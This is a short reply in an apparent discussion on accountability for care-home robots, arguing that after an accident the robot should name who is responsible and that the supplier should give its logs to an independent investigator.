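The reply is right about who has the duty, but the duty is of no use to a resident who doesn't know there is someone to complain to. The care home can deal with much of this in the contract. After an accident, the robot should say who is responsible for it and how to reach them, information the black box draft already requires it to have on record. The supplier should give the logs to an independent investigator and should have to answer questions about its own decisions, whatever the robot has said.
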